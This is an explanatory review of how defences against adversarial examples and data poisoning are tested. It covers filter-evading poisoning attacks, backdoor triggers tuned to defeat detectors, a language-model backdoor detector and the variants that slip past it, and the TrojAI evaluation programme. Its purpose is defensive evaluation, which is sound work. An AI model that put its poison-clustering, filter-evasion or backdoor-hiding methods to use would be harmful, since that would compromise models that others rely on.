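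New defences continue to rely on properties that can mask gradients. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method that moves units' potentials away from the firing threshold, because a small disturbance can flip units close to it. The method also makes the gradients sparser and the firing partly random. Moving the potentials could make a network more robust, but sparse gradients and random firing would weaken a standard attack even on a network that was no more robust than before. Robust accuracy under standard attacks cannot separate these effects. A tester could separate them by adjusting the surrogate gradient to each unit and averaging over the random firing.

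### What a break proves

A successful break is easy to verify. The attacker provides the altered images, and anyone can measure how far each one is from its original and run the defence on it. If the images are within the allowed distance and the model misclassifies them, the claimed robust accuracy was too high, even if the attacker misunderstands why the attack worked.

The result applies to the model the attacker tested. Zhang and colleagues used the designers' training code, so their evidence is stronger than that of Brendel and Bethge, who had to rebuild the saturated networks from a description. Brendel and Bethge showed that the training method can produce robustness that is only apparent, so it was again up to the designers to prove that their networks were robust.

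Breaking a defence is weaker evidence against the biological idea behind it than against the defence itself. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated might help in another form, if a strong adaptive test supported them. In the forms tested, the biological component added little. The saturated sigmoid network had 1.7% accuracy, no better than the 2.5% of an ordinary network under plain FGSM, and adversarial training worked less well with k-winners-take-all than without it. These results are not evidence about whether real brains resist such attacks, which would have to be tested in animals and people.

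A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, however long it runs. Nayebi and Ganguli's 30 million steps were less informative than the single step that Brendel and Bethge took with a repaired gradient. A failure is stronger evidence if the same attack has passed a unit test, the tester has tried the known remedies for masked gradients, and people with no stake in the defence have also tried to break it. Adversarial training earned its reputation this way, and according to Zimmermann and colleagues, it was the only empirical approach that had withstood years of such attempts by 2022.

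Masked gradients can also make a network look safe against some poisoning attacks. If a tester built poisons like the altered dog pictures of Shafahi and colleagues by computing gradients through a saturated or spiking network, many of those gradients might be zero, and the poisons would fail even if the network was unsafe. The tester would learn more by also building the poisons on an ordinary network or with a repaired gradient. Masking doesn't protect against simple triggers such as the yellow square, which need no gradients.

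## Poisons optimised against a known defence

The teams that broke the neuron- and vision-inspired defences worked on trained models. When an attack failed, they could study the gradients, change the attack and try again on the same network. A poisoner has to release the poisons before the network exists. The network's weights will depend on random starting values, the order of the training images and developer choices that the poisoner may have to guess. To check one set of poisons properly, the poisoner has to train a stand-in network from scratch, and success there does not guarantee success on the real one.

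### Who moves last

The developer also gets to act after the poisoner has committed. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where this matters greatly. Some companies collect photographs from the web and train face-recognition systems on them. Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that slightly alter people's photographs before they post them, so that a system trained on the altered photographs will fail to recognise those people in unaltered ones. In poisoning terms, the person protecting their privacy is the attacker and the company is the defender.

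Both tools work at first. Using photographs of 530 celebrities, the researchers tested one protected person at a time, with all of that person's online pictures altered, and averaged the results over 20 people. A standard recogniser misidentified the protected people 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

Because the tools are public, the company can respond by running them on faces it already has and training its recogniser to treat the altered and unaltered versions of a face alike. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the recogniser made no more errors on protected people than on others. The company can also wait for better recognisers. The 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it was built to fool, but failed against a newer one called MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general-purpose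 model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions.

A new version of either tool could target CLIP too, but it would not help with pictures that the company has already collected. In one experiment, a person had altered half their pictures with the original Fawkes and half with the 2021 version. The 2021 version could fool the recogniser completely when used on every picture, but with this mix the recogniser's error rate was only 6%, because it could rely on the pictures altered with the original Fawkes.

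Moving last helps the defender here because the poisoner cannot withdraw or change the pictures, and the company keeps them and can retrain whenever it likes. Faces also change slowly, so old pictures stay useful for years, and the company loses little if its system misses some people in the meantime.

Other defenders cannot rely on having the last move. A backdoor in a road-sign classifier could cause a crash before anyone retrains it. A spam filter needs recent email, so each new batch gives the poisoner another chance. In evasion the order is reversed, because the defender must commit to a model before the attacker, who can then study it.

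The order of moves also depends on when the defence became public. A poisoner who has read the paper describing an immune-inspired filter moves after the filter's designers, even though the poisoning happens before training. In a fair test, the poisoner should therefore receive a full description of the filter, and the filter should then stay unchanged.

### Poisoning as a constrained problem

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) works out how a poisoner who knows the defence would attack a filter that discards unusual training data. The paper studies linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. For an email, each feature is the number of times a particular word appears. The poisoner carries out an availability attack, which aims to make the classifier err as often as possible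 on ordinary inputs.

The attacker's problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{D_p}\quad & \text{test error of } \hat\theta\\
\text{subject to}\quad & |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c|\\
\text{where}\quad & \beta = B(D_c\cup D_p)\\
& \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\, L\big(\theta;\,(D_c\cup D_p)\cap F_\beta\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here D_c is the clean training data, D_p is the set of poisons, and ε is the budget, which limits the number of poisons rather than the size of pixel changes, as it does in evasion. B is the procedure that fits the filter, β is what the filter learns from the data, such as the average of each class, and F_β is the set of points that the filter accepts. The defender trains on the accepted points to get the weights θ̂.

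The poisons influence the final classifier, and they also influence the filter meant to catch them, because the defender fits the filter to clean and poisoned data together. To make this problem manageable, Koh and colleagues require every poison to lie inside F_β, assume that the filter discards no clean data, and replace the error rate with a smoother measure of loss.

They gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know so much, but a defence that withstands this attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

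The five filters use different ideas of what is unusual:

| Filter | Training points it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class average when measured only along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that the main patterns of variation in the data represent badly |
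| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data.

The attacker can get poisons past the filters in two ways. The L2 and slab filters depend on class averages, which a few poisons can hardly move, so the attacker can treat these filters' limits as fixed and search for poisons within them. The other three filters are more sensitive to small groups of points, so the attacker can put many poisons in nearly the same place. Each poison then has close neighbours, and the model is more likely to fit the whole group, which lowers the loss of each point in it.

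Koh and colleagues prove that grouping the poisons need not make them less damaging to the two common linear classifiers they consider, support vector machines and logistic regression. If the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class, an attacker who can produce a classifier with scattered poisons can also produce it with the same number of poisons at two locations, one in each class. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) In practice the filter shifts a little as the poisons move, so the fixed region is an approximation.

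### Three ways to find the poisons

The attacker still has to find the best locations, and each candidate location changes the classifier the defender ends up with. Koh and colleagues built three attacks that avoid retraining the classifier for every small change.

The influence attack follows a gradient from the poison to the test loss:

$$\frac{dL}{d\tilde x}=\sum_j \frac{dL}{d\hat\theta_j}\cdot\frac{d\hat\theta_j}{d\tilde x}$$

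The sum runs over the classifier's weights. In each term, the first factor is how much the test loss would change if that weight changed. The second is how much that weight would change if the poison x̃ moved slightly. The attacker can estimate this second factor from the curvature of the training loss. After each step, the attack moves any poison that has left the accepted region back to the nearest point inside it, much as PGD does with an image.

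The KKT attack starts from the other end. The attacker first picks a set of bad weights, called decoy parameters, that make many mistakes on the test data but fit the clean training data tolerably well. One way to get them is to train a classifier on the clean data plus some test examples with the wrong labels. The attacker then looks for poisons that would lead the defender to those weights. Training stops when the gradients of the loss balance, so the poisons must cancel out the pull of the clean data:

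$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta^{*};x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta^{*};x,y)=0$$

θ* stands for the decoy parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example. The formula leaves out the usual penalty on large weights. The first sum does not depend on the poisons, so the attacker computes it once and then adjusts the poisons until the second sum cancels it as nearly as possible.

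The min-max attack replaces the test loss with the loss on the training data, which is a reasonable substitute when both come from the same source. The attacker repeatedly adds the acceptable point that the current classifier gets most wrong, then updates the classifier. In an earlier version, the classifier never learned to fit the poisons, so the loss filter caught them. Koh and colleagues fixed this by allowing only points that have a low loss under the decoy parameters. These points pull the classifier towards the decoy parameters and look normal once it reaches them.

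They tested the attacks on Enron, a collection of genuine emails and spam, and on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative. They ran each attack against every filter separately. The table gives the error under whichever filter worked best for the defender.

| Attack, with 3% poison | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
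|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The attacker added about 124 messages to the Enron training set, or 3% of its 4,137 messages. These raised the number of mistakes on the 1,035 test messages from about 30 to about 245. The filters cut 5% of the whole training set, which is more than 200 messages and enough to include all the poison, but they removed the wrong ones.

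Older attacks were much weaker. A gradient attack never pushed the error on Enron above 10%, even after the researchers adapted it to stay within the L2 and slab limits. The earlier min-max attack reached 10.0%. A designer who tested only against these attacks could have reported that filtering holds the error to about 10%, when a better attack more than doubles that.

The filters did better on image data. With the same budget, the influence attack barely affected a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, and it raised the error on dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the L2 and slab filters limit the damage on those digits. A result from one data set can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the filters, the type of attack and the budget are the same.

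The attacks also worked under some wrong assumptions about the defender. On Enron, Koh and colleagues changed the defender's training method and, separately, its loss function without telling the attacker. The poisons still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. That filter's decisions depend most on the details of training, which suggests that a poisoner needs a wide safety margin against any filter that uses the trained model.

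They also found that more regularisation generally increased the error when the defender used the L2 filter, apparently because the classifier could no longer fit the clean data and the poisons at the same time. Regularisation is a standard precaution that penalises large weights, which limits how far a few examples can move a classifier. A test with a weak attack could easily miss this increase in error.

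A person checking the data might spot these poisons, because they can carry wrong labels and a message built from optimised word counts may not make grammatical sense. The speed of the KKT attack depends on properties of linear classifiers that deep networks lack, so its timings don't show how much effort it would take to attack a large image model.

### Clusters and nearest neighbours

The grouping trick matters for immune-inspired detectors because many of them judge a point by its distance from other points. Suppose a detector flags any training point far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. A defender runs it on 1,000 clean points and 30 poisons, a poison rate of just under 3%.

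If the attacker scatters the 30 poisons far from the clean data and from each other, each one is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour and the detector flags it. If the attacker instead places them as five groups of six identical points, every poison has five others at the same spot, so the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour is zero. This is the lowest possible score, so the poison passes however far its group is from the clean data. If the detector discards the highest-scoring 5% of points, all 51 points it removes are clean.

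Group size is critical. In a group of five, each poison has only four neighbours within the group, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is outside it and the detector flags the poison.

Removing exact duplicates would stop this version of the attack, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. The poisons still pass if they stay closer to each other than clean points usually are. The defender could also look at more neighbours. If the detector uses the 30th-nearest neighbour, it flags the poisons even when all 30 form a single group, because each has only 29 others near it. But it would also flag genuine points from categories with 30 or fewer examples, such as an unusual road sign. The right number of neighbours depends on how many poisons the attacker may add, which the defender usually doesn't know.

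In experiments on real data, Koh and colleagues found that the influence attack would have done just as much damage without the nearest-neighbour filter. The L2 filter was essential because it limits how far a poison can be from the rest of its class. A detector that only checks whether a point has close neighbours does not limit this distance.

Negative selection, in which an immune-inspired system discards candidate detectors that match normal data, may avoid the problem. If the designers build the detectors from trusted data alone, the poisons cannot affect what counts as normal. Six identical poisons far from the trusted data are then each as anomalous as one would be alone, and a detector covering that region will flag all six.

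The second part of the attack still applies, though. A poisoner who knows the detectors can search for the most harmful points that none of them matches. These points may lie among the normal data or in gaps the detectors leave. Koh and colleagues designed the poisons for their main results to stay within limits computed from clean data, so most should also pass an L2 or slab filter fitted only to trusted data. Freshly drawn random detectors would hide the exact gaps, but the attacker could still aim for the region that any set of detectors has to accept.

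The protection also disappears if the system learns from unverified data. An immune network whose detectors multiply in response to similar inputs, or a memory like the one in RAILS, could come to treat a group of poisons as normal. A tester should therefore refit the detector on the poisoned data at every step of the attack if the real system would do so, and otherwise leave it fixed.

### Qi and colleagues on separable poisons

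Filters for deep networks usually examine activations, which Koh and colleagues studied only in the dog and fish data. Many of these filters assume that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters inside a network, a property called latent separability. In 2022, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a poisoner can suppress this separation. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two attacks that came out of Qi's work, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch.

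Both attacks use two techniques. The poisoner adds the trigger to some training images but leaves their labels correct, which weakens the link the network learns between the trigger and the target class. The poisoner also trains the network on only part of the trigger, or a fainter version of it, and uses the full trigger in the attack. The network then has no single strong signal that separates the poisoned images from the rest.

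Mo and colleagues tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 against a plain square trigger and against Adap-Blend. They report F1, which is high only if a detector catches most of the triggered images and raises few false alarms. STRIP scored 97.3% on the square but 8.2% on Adap-Blend. SCAn scored 86.5% on the square but caught nothing on Adap-Blend. The two tests used different triggers, so Adap-Blend's tricks may not explain the whole drop, but testing only with the square would not have revealed it.

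Adap-Blend is adaptive against filters that rely on latent separability, but it is a fixed attack against a defence that works on some other principle.

### How three recent defences tested themselves

In three papers from 2025 and 2026, designers wrote adaptive tests for their own defences. None of these defences is biologically inspired. In all three tests, the attacker can change the training data and labels but not the training process.

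*TED-LaST* detects triggered images that arrive after training. At each layer of the network, it finds the nearest reference image from the class the network predicted and records that image's rank among all the neighbours. A triggered stop sign starts out among stop signs and ends up among speed-limit signs, so its ranks change more from layer to layer than those of a genuine speed-limit sign. The detector gives more weight to the layers that separate the classes best, and learns what is normal for each class from a small set of clean images.

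The same team had designed an earlier version, TED, and showed that Adap-Blend cut its F1 to 69.4%. The new version scored 93.7% on the same attack. Mo and colleagues then combined the two tricks with a third, in which one trigger leads to different classes depending on the original image. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 that used different combinations of tricks, the new detector's F1 ranged from 85.6% to 99.5%. Its precision at the lowest F1 was 92.0%, and the two figures together imply that it missed about one triggered image in five.

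All these tricks are general-purpose, and nobody computed the detector's score for a candidate poison and tried to lower it. An attacker targeting this detector would train a stand-in network and adjust the trigger so that images carrying it move smoothly towards the target class, with small changes in rank at every layer. Ranks change in jumps, so they give no useful gradient, but the attacker could use the underlying distances as a smooth substitute, as others have done for components of evasion defences.

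Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP to check the labels in a training set. Their defence first trains a network on the suspect data and then gives every image two scores:

$$S^{\text{CLIP}}=-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x)\qquad S^{\text{model}}=-\log p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)$$

Here y is the label supplied with image x, and p is the probability that CLIP or the suspect network gives to that label. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" gets a high score from CLIP because CLIP gives that label a low probability. A clean-label poison may get a very low score from the suspect network early in training, because the trigger makes it easy to learn. The defence treats an image as poisoned if its CLIP score is in the top 10% or its suspect-network score is in the bottom 10%. It then trains the network to forget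 those images, using CLIP's predictions as a guide.

For their adaptive test, Xu and colleagues made a clean-label trigger harder to learn by randomly hiding half of it, reducing its opacity, or both. They also tried to confuse CLIP with images that mix the features of two classes and carry the label of a third. The attacks succeeded 77.7–100% of the time without the defence and 0.3–2.4% of the time with it.

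The researchers' own explanation shows why the mixed images were a poor way to fool CLIP. CLIP may split its prediction between the two classes in the picture, but nothing there favours the third, so the label still looks wrong. An attacker who wanted a low CLIP score would alter the stop sign until CLIP classified it as a speed-limit sign. CLIP is public, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that it is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so PGD would be an obvious method. The attacker would also have to keep the second score out of the bottom 10%, perhaps with a weaker trigger. Both limits are constraints of the kind Koh and colleagues describe, and an attacker could check them on a private copy. Xu and colleagues did not try such an attack.

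They did test how much the defence depends on CLIP's accuracy by adding random noise to its answers. On a set of small photographs, attack success stayed at or below 5% even when CLIP was right only 7.5% of the time. But random mistakes are much less dangerous than mistakes an attacker chooses. On a set of house numbers that CLIP reads very badly, one ordinary fixed attack succeeded 100% of the time with the defence on. An attacker who could make CLIP equally unreliable on just the poisoned images might get a similar result on other data.

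*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) contains the most directly targeted attacks. The paper's defence adds a small side branch that runs from the network's input straight to its final classifier. Triggers are usually simpler than real objects, so the side branch learns them first. Extra terms in the training loss keep the side branch and the main network from learning the same thing. After training, the developer discards the side branch, which removes the backdoor too.

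Zhu and colleagues wrote three attacks, each aimed at one part of this mechanism. The first makes the network learn the poisons slowly, the second makes them hard for the side branch in particular to learn, and the third makes the activations of a triggered image resemble those of the clean original. For each attack, the attacker trains a stand-in network and uses gradients to adjust the poisons during training, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255.

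| Attack | Attack success on the attacker's own network | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Hard for the side branch | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Activations like clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The results look excellent but lack a necessary comparison with an undefended network retrained from new random weights. The figures in the middle column come from networks that trained while the attacker was adjusting the poisons, whereas the defended networks started again from new random weights. Zhu and colleagues themselves attribute the low success rates to this, saying that the optimised triggers do not carry over well to a retrained network. If so, the same poisons might also have failed on a retrained network with no defence. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall in success rate is due to the side branch.

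The attacker also did little optimisation, making ten passes through the data with three gradient steps at a time and a step size of 0.001. In ordinary PGD on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, three such steps would use less than a tenth of the permitted change.

Another of their experiments suggests a more promising attack. On CIFAR-10, the defence with its default side branch reduced the success rate of WaNet, which warps images slightly, to 1.33%. With a smaller or larger side branch, or one without its attention component, WaNet succeeded more than 80% of the time. The defence therefore works on this attack only if the side branch's capacity suits the trigger. An attacker who knows the default size could look for triggers that do not suit it.

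None of the three attackers was strong enough to support a claim of robustness against an informed poisoner. Zhu and colleagues chose the best objectives but did not show that their poisons still worked after retraining. Xu and colleagues used triggers that worked on an undefended network, but designed them by hand and aimed one badly. Mo and colleagues tested the widest range of tricks but optimised none against their own detector.

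### Building a fair adaptive poisoner

In a fair test, the poisoner should know the defence, its final settings, the type of network and the clean training data. The poisoner should not know the final network's random starting weights, because the developer draws them after the poisons are in place and can draw new ones at any time. If the designers think a real attacker would know less, they can add a second test in which the poisoner knows less, and report both.

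The secret weights need not defeat the attacker. Evasion attackers deal with a randomised defence by averaging over many random draws, and a poisoner can do the same with training runs:

$$\max_{D_p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ASR}\big(\mathrm{train}_{r_i}(D_c\cup D_p)\big)$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, "train" includes the whole defence, and each r is a new draw of the starting weights and data order. Poisons that work on ten different stand-in networks are more likely to work on an eleventh. If Zhu and colleagues had optimised their poisons this way, poor transfer would have been a less likely explanation for their results.

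The budget should be a maximum, so that the attacker can use fewer poisons if a smaller number would evade the filter better. The test should also state whether the attacker may choose the labels and how far a poison may differ from a genuine example.

Computing time is an obstacle for large models, but it doesn't justify skipping this test on the small data sets that most designers use. Zhu and colleagues report that training with their defence on CIFAR-10 takes 1,332 seconds on a workstation with one graphics card. At that speed, a tester could try 100 sets of poisons in about 37 hours. Faster approximations can narrow the search first, as the KKT attack does for linear classifiers, leaving full training runs for the best candidates. Designers should report how many runs the attacker had, because a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence for a defence if the attacker had only one attempt.

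Trying many candidate sets of poisons can be unfair to the defence. If a tester trains one network on each of 100 sets and reports the highest success rate, some of that success will be luck. The tester should pick the best set using one group of training runs, then measure it on new runs with different random starting weights and report the average success rate and the spread. An attacker who needs only one success may care about the best case, while a company that retrains every month may care more about how often the attack works.

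The tester also needs the usual run with the defence off, again training the network from new random weights. Otherwise a low attack success rate with the defence on may come from retraining alone.

Poisons designed to evade a defence may be weaker even when the defence is off. In experiments by Mo and colleagues, a plain trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but a version that combined correct labels with partial triggers succeeded only 69.7% of the time. A defence that forces attackers to use weaker poisons is therefore beneficial even if it detects none of them. To measure that benefit, the tester should search for the poisons that succeed most often against the complete defended system, and compare their success rate with that of the best unrestricted poisons on an undefended system.

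## Held-out poisons and sequestered test sets

Optimising poisons against a particular defence takes skill and a lot of computing time. A simpler precaution is to test the defence on held-out poisons, which its designers did not see while building and tuning it. This prevents designers from tuning the defence to the test, but the result depends on how much the held-out poisons differ from those the designers used.

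### Four degrees of holding out

Suppose designers build a filter to remove poisoned pictures from a road-sign training set, and the only poisons they have are stop signs with a yellow square. A tester could hold out poisons in four ways:

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Samples of a known poison | Other stop signs with the same yellow square |
| Triggers of a known type | Stop signs with a green triangle |
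| The type of attack | Signs with a slight warp and no sticker |
| An attack designed after the designers froze the filter | Whatever poison the tester finds that gets past the finished filter |

The designers have 1,000 poisoned pictures of signs, build the filter with 800 and hold out 200. The filter learns to discard any picture with a bright yellow patch near the bottom. It catches 198 of the 200 held-out poisons, so the designers can truthfully report a 99% detection rate on them. It also wrongly discards 1% of clean pictures. If an attacker instead poisons pictures by warping them slightly, as WaNet does, the filter has no yellow patch to find and discards only about 2 poisons in 200, the same share as for clean pictures.

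Adding more signs with yellow squares would not have revealed this weakness. All 200 pictures test whether the filter recognises the same trigger, so they provide almost no evidence about others. If the designers had used stickers of many shapes and colours, the filter might have learned to look for any sticker. It would then have caught the green triangle but still missed the warping.

An immune-inspired filter can also overfit to known poisons if it clones the detectors that match them. Negative selection builds its detectors without using poisons, but its designers may still tune the matching threshold on known ones.

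*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measures how detection changes as backdoors become less familiar. The detector has no biological model and looks for backdoors in fine-tuned language models. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and produces a single page listing the words most affected. A second language model reads the page and judges whether the fine-tuning did anything suspicious. Bulut designed the page using a backdoor that makes a model write code contacting a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of the correct one. Bulut then fixed the instructions, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set.

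| Backdoor in the test | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Address ending in ".invalid", as in the design phase | 40 of 47 |
| Address ending in ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |

The detector also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It did well on a new ending but worse on backdoors that worked differently. The groups are small, so the middle rows are imprecise, but a poisoner who read the results could simply change one character. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

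The training method mattered as much as the backdoor. When Bulut planted backdoors using LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices instead of changing all its weights, the detector found none of the 48. A tester who varies only the poison would miss this kind of failure.

### How TrojAI kept its models hidden

Designers who hold out their own poisons have to resist looking at them. With a sequestered test set, a third party keeps the poisons and runs the submitted defences itself. The US programme TrojAI, which IARPA started in 2020, did this on a large scale. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026.

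TrojAI addressed cases where an organisation had acquired a finished model from an outside developer, possibly without its training data, and wanted to know whether it contained a backdoor, called a trojan in the programme. The main task was therefore to sort poisoned models from clean ones, and filters for training data were largely out of scope. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as lead contractors. Other teams could also enter.

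Each round of the programme covered one kind of task, such as classifying images, answering questions or detecting malware. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually divided it into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could build detectors. They withheld the test set, which determined the official scores, and a holdout set, which they used to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

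*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how NIST tested trojan detectors on hidden models. Each team uploaded its detector in a container, a single file that included all the software the detector needed. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied each container to a virtual machine, cut off the network connection and ran the detector on the hidden models. It then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and could check for software faults on a separate server, which used a few models from the public training set.

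NIST ran the teams' detectors itself. It had considered sending the test models to the teams, which would have been easier for everyone, but details of the backdoors could then have leaked to them. People could also have inspected the models by hand, and the programme's goal was detectors that worked without human help.

Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models for the official sets, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Later rounds gave the teams far fewer examples, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned model, to encourage detectors that did not depend on training with many similar backdoors.

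A sequestered set is useful as a test only while it stays hidden. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) offers the 144 holdout models from an object-detection round for download. These models are useful for research, but a tester can no longer assume that the designers of a new detector have not seen them.

### Scoring a detector

A TrojAI detector gave each model a probability of being poisoned. At first, the main measure was cross-entropy:

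$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here n is the number of models, y is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and a team "beat" an early round if it scored below 0.345, about half that.

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a detector judges ten models, gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9% nine times, and is equally confident in the wrong answer once. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, no better than guessing, although it is right 90% of the time. If the team limits every probability to between 0.1 and 0.9, the same detector scores 0.33 and passes the round. Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to do this and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

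The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so limiting the probabilities does not help.

A buyer cannot work out from a high ROC-AUC alone where to set the threshold or how many alarms will be false. Both depend on how common backdoors are, and backdoors are probably much rarer in practice than in TrojAI, where half the models had one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half the models are poisoned, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one model in 1,000 is poisoned.

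Some later rounds asked teams to remove backdoors instead of detecting them. The score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack's success that the defence removed by the share of accuracy that the model kept:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

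If a defence cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set at 1, so a defence that leaves the model unchanged scores 1.

That rule makes the average hard to interpret. In an October 2024 round on language models, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, yet attacks on the poisoned models succeeded 66% of the time. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so a defence that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. Separate scores for clean and poisoned models would have made it easier to see how small the improvement was.

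### Fitting the test or fitting the round

A team that received a new score every 12 hours could tune its detector to the hidden models by trial and error. The testers checked for this by comparing scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 image round. A detector tuned to the test set should score clearly higher on it than on the holdout set.

They did not find such a gap in the three series of submissions they present, but they did find overfitting to the public training models. After a poor first attempt, a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors that did very well on the training set and badly on both hidden sets. Its next detector did worse on the training set but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. Without the hidden sets, the three earlier detectors would have looked better.

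The test and holdout sets came from the same round, though, with the same kinds of models and triggers. To test detectors on larger changes, the testers ran the entries from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the other rounds' models. In the December round, a team from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August and February. None of the Perspecta team's December entries worked well on the February models, although some still worked on the August ones. Its February entries did better, scoring well on the February and August models and reasonably on the December ones.

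A detector can pass a properly sequestered test and fail a few months later on the same general task. Reese and colleagues say that teams put much of their effort into tuning for each round, which limited how well the early detectors generalised. Running old entries on each new round would measure generalisation with little extra work, because the organiser already has the containers.

The detectors also made different mistakes. For the December 2020 round, the testers combined the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams and reached a cross-entropy of 0.148 on holdout models. Combining just five of these detectors reached 0.149, while combinations from any one team were clearly worse.

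### Natural trojans

A clean model can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. If most pictures of cows in a training set show grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. TrojAI's testers called such weaknesses "natural trojans" but later preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because no one had intended them.

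Natural shortcuts cause trouble for trigger inversion, a common detection method. The detector searches for a small change that sends many different inputs to the same class, and reports a backdoor if it finds one. In a clean model, that change may exploit a natural shortcut. The tester must then mark the detector as wrong because nobody poisoned the model, even though the attack it found works. The detector can't see how the model was trained, because it can examine only the finished model.

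Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that might have this problem. For every round up to the twelfth, they used each team's best detector to find the clean models that at most half of the detectors had judged correctly. In most rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean models. In a March 2021 round on text sentiment, 36 of the 252 clean models fell into this group, and half of those had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use.

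In some rounds, the misjudged models had also received stronger adversarial training. Such training, which guards against evasion, may therefore make a clean model look poisoned. This matters to anyone who adds a biologically inspired defence to an adversarially trained network. These are only correlations, and the team did not establish that the misjudged models had exploitable shortcuts.

The team looked for exploitable weaknesses more directly in the September 2022 round, which used traffic signs. For each model, clean or poisoned, they used gradients to design patches that would change its output. Large patches worked on both kinds of model. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, generally worked less well. On poisoned models, some of the most successful patches worked by activating the planted backdoor. Once the team set those aside, no small patch succeeded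 more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. The team concluded that natural vulnerabilities had not distorted the scores.

Elsewhere in the final report, Reese and colleagues say that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives. Both statements may be true, because the September 2022 round was unusually easy. Only one of its 108 clean models fooled at least half of the teams' detectors. The patch experiment would be more informative on a round with dozens of misjudged models.

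A natural trigger can also be something other than an object, such as the time of day. The Johns Hopkins team trained a model to identify buildings in satellite photographs and found that its error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The hour may stand in for something else, such as which places the satellite photographed then, so changing the hour alone might have no effect.

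The question is still open for language models. The final report has a chapter on natural trojans in these models, but its experiments examine only planted ones. In one experiment, two trigger words received more attention inside models poisoned with them than inside a clean model, but this result doesn't help identify a shortcut that arose on its own.

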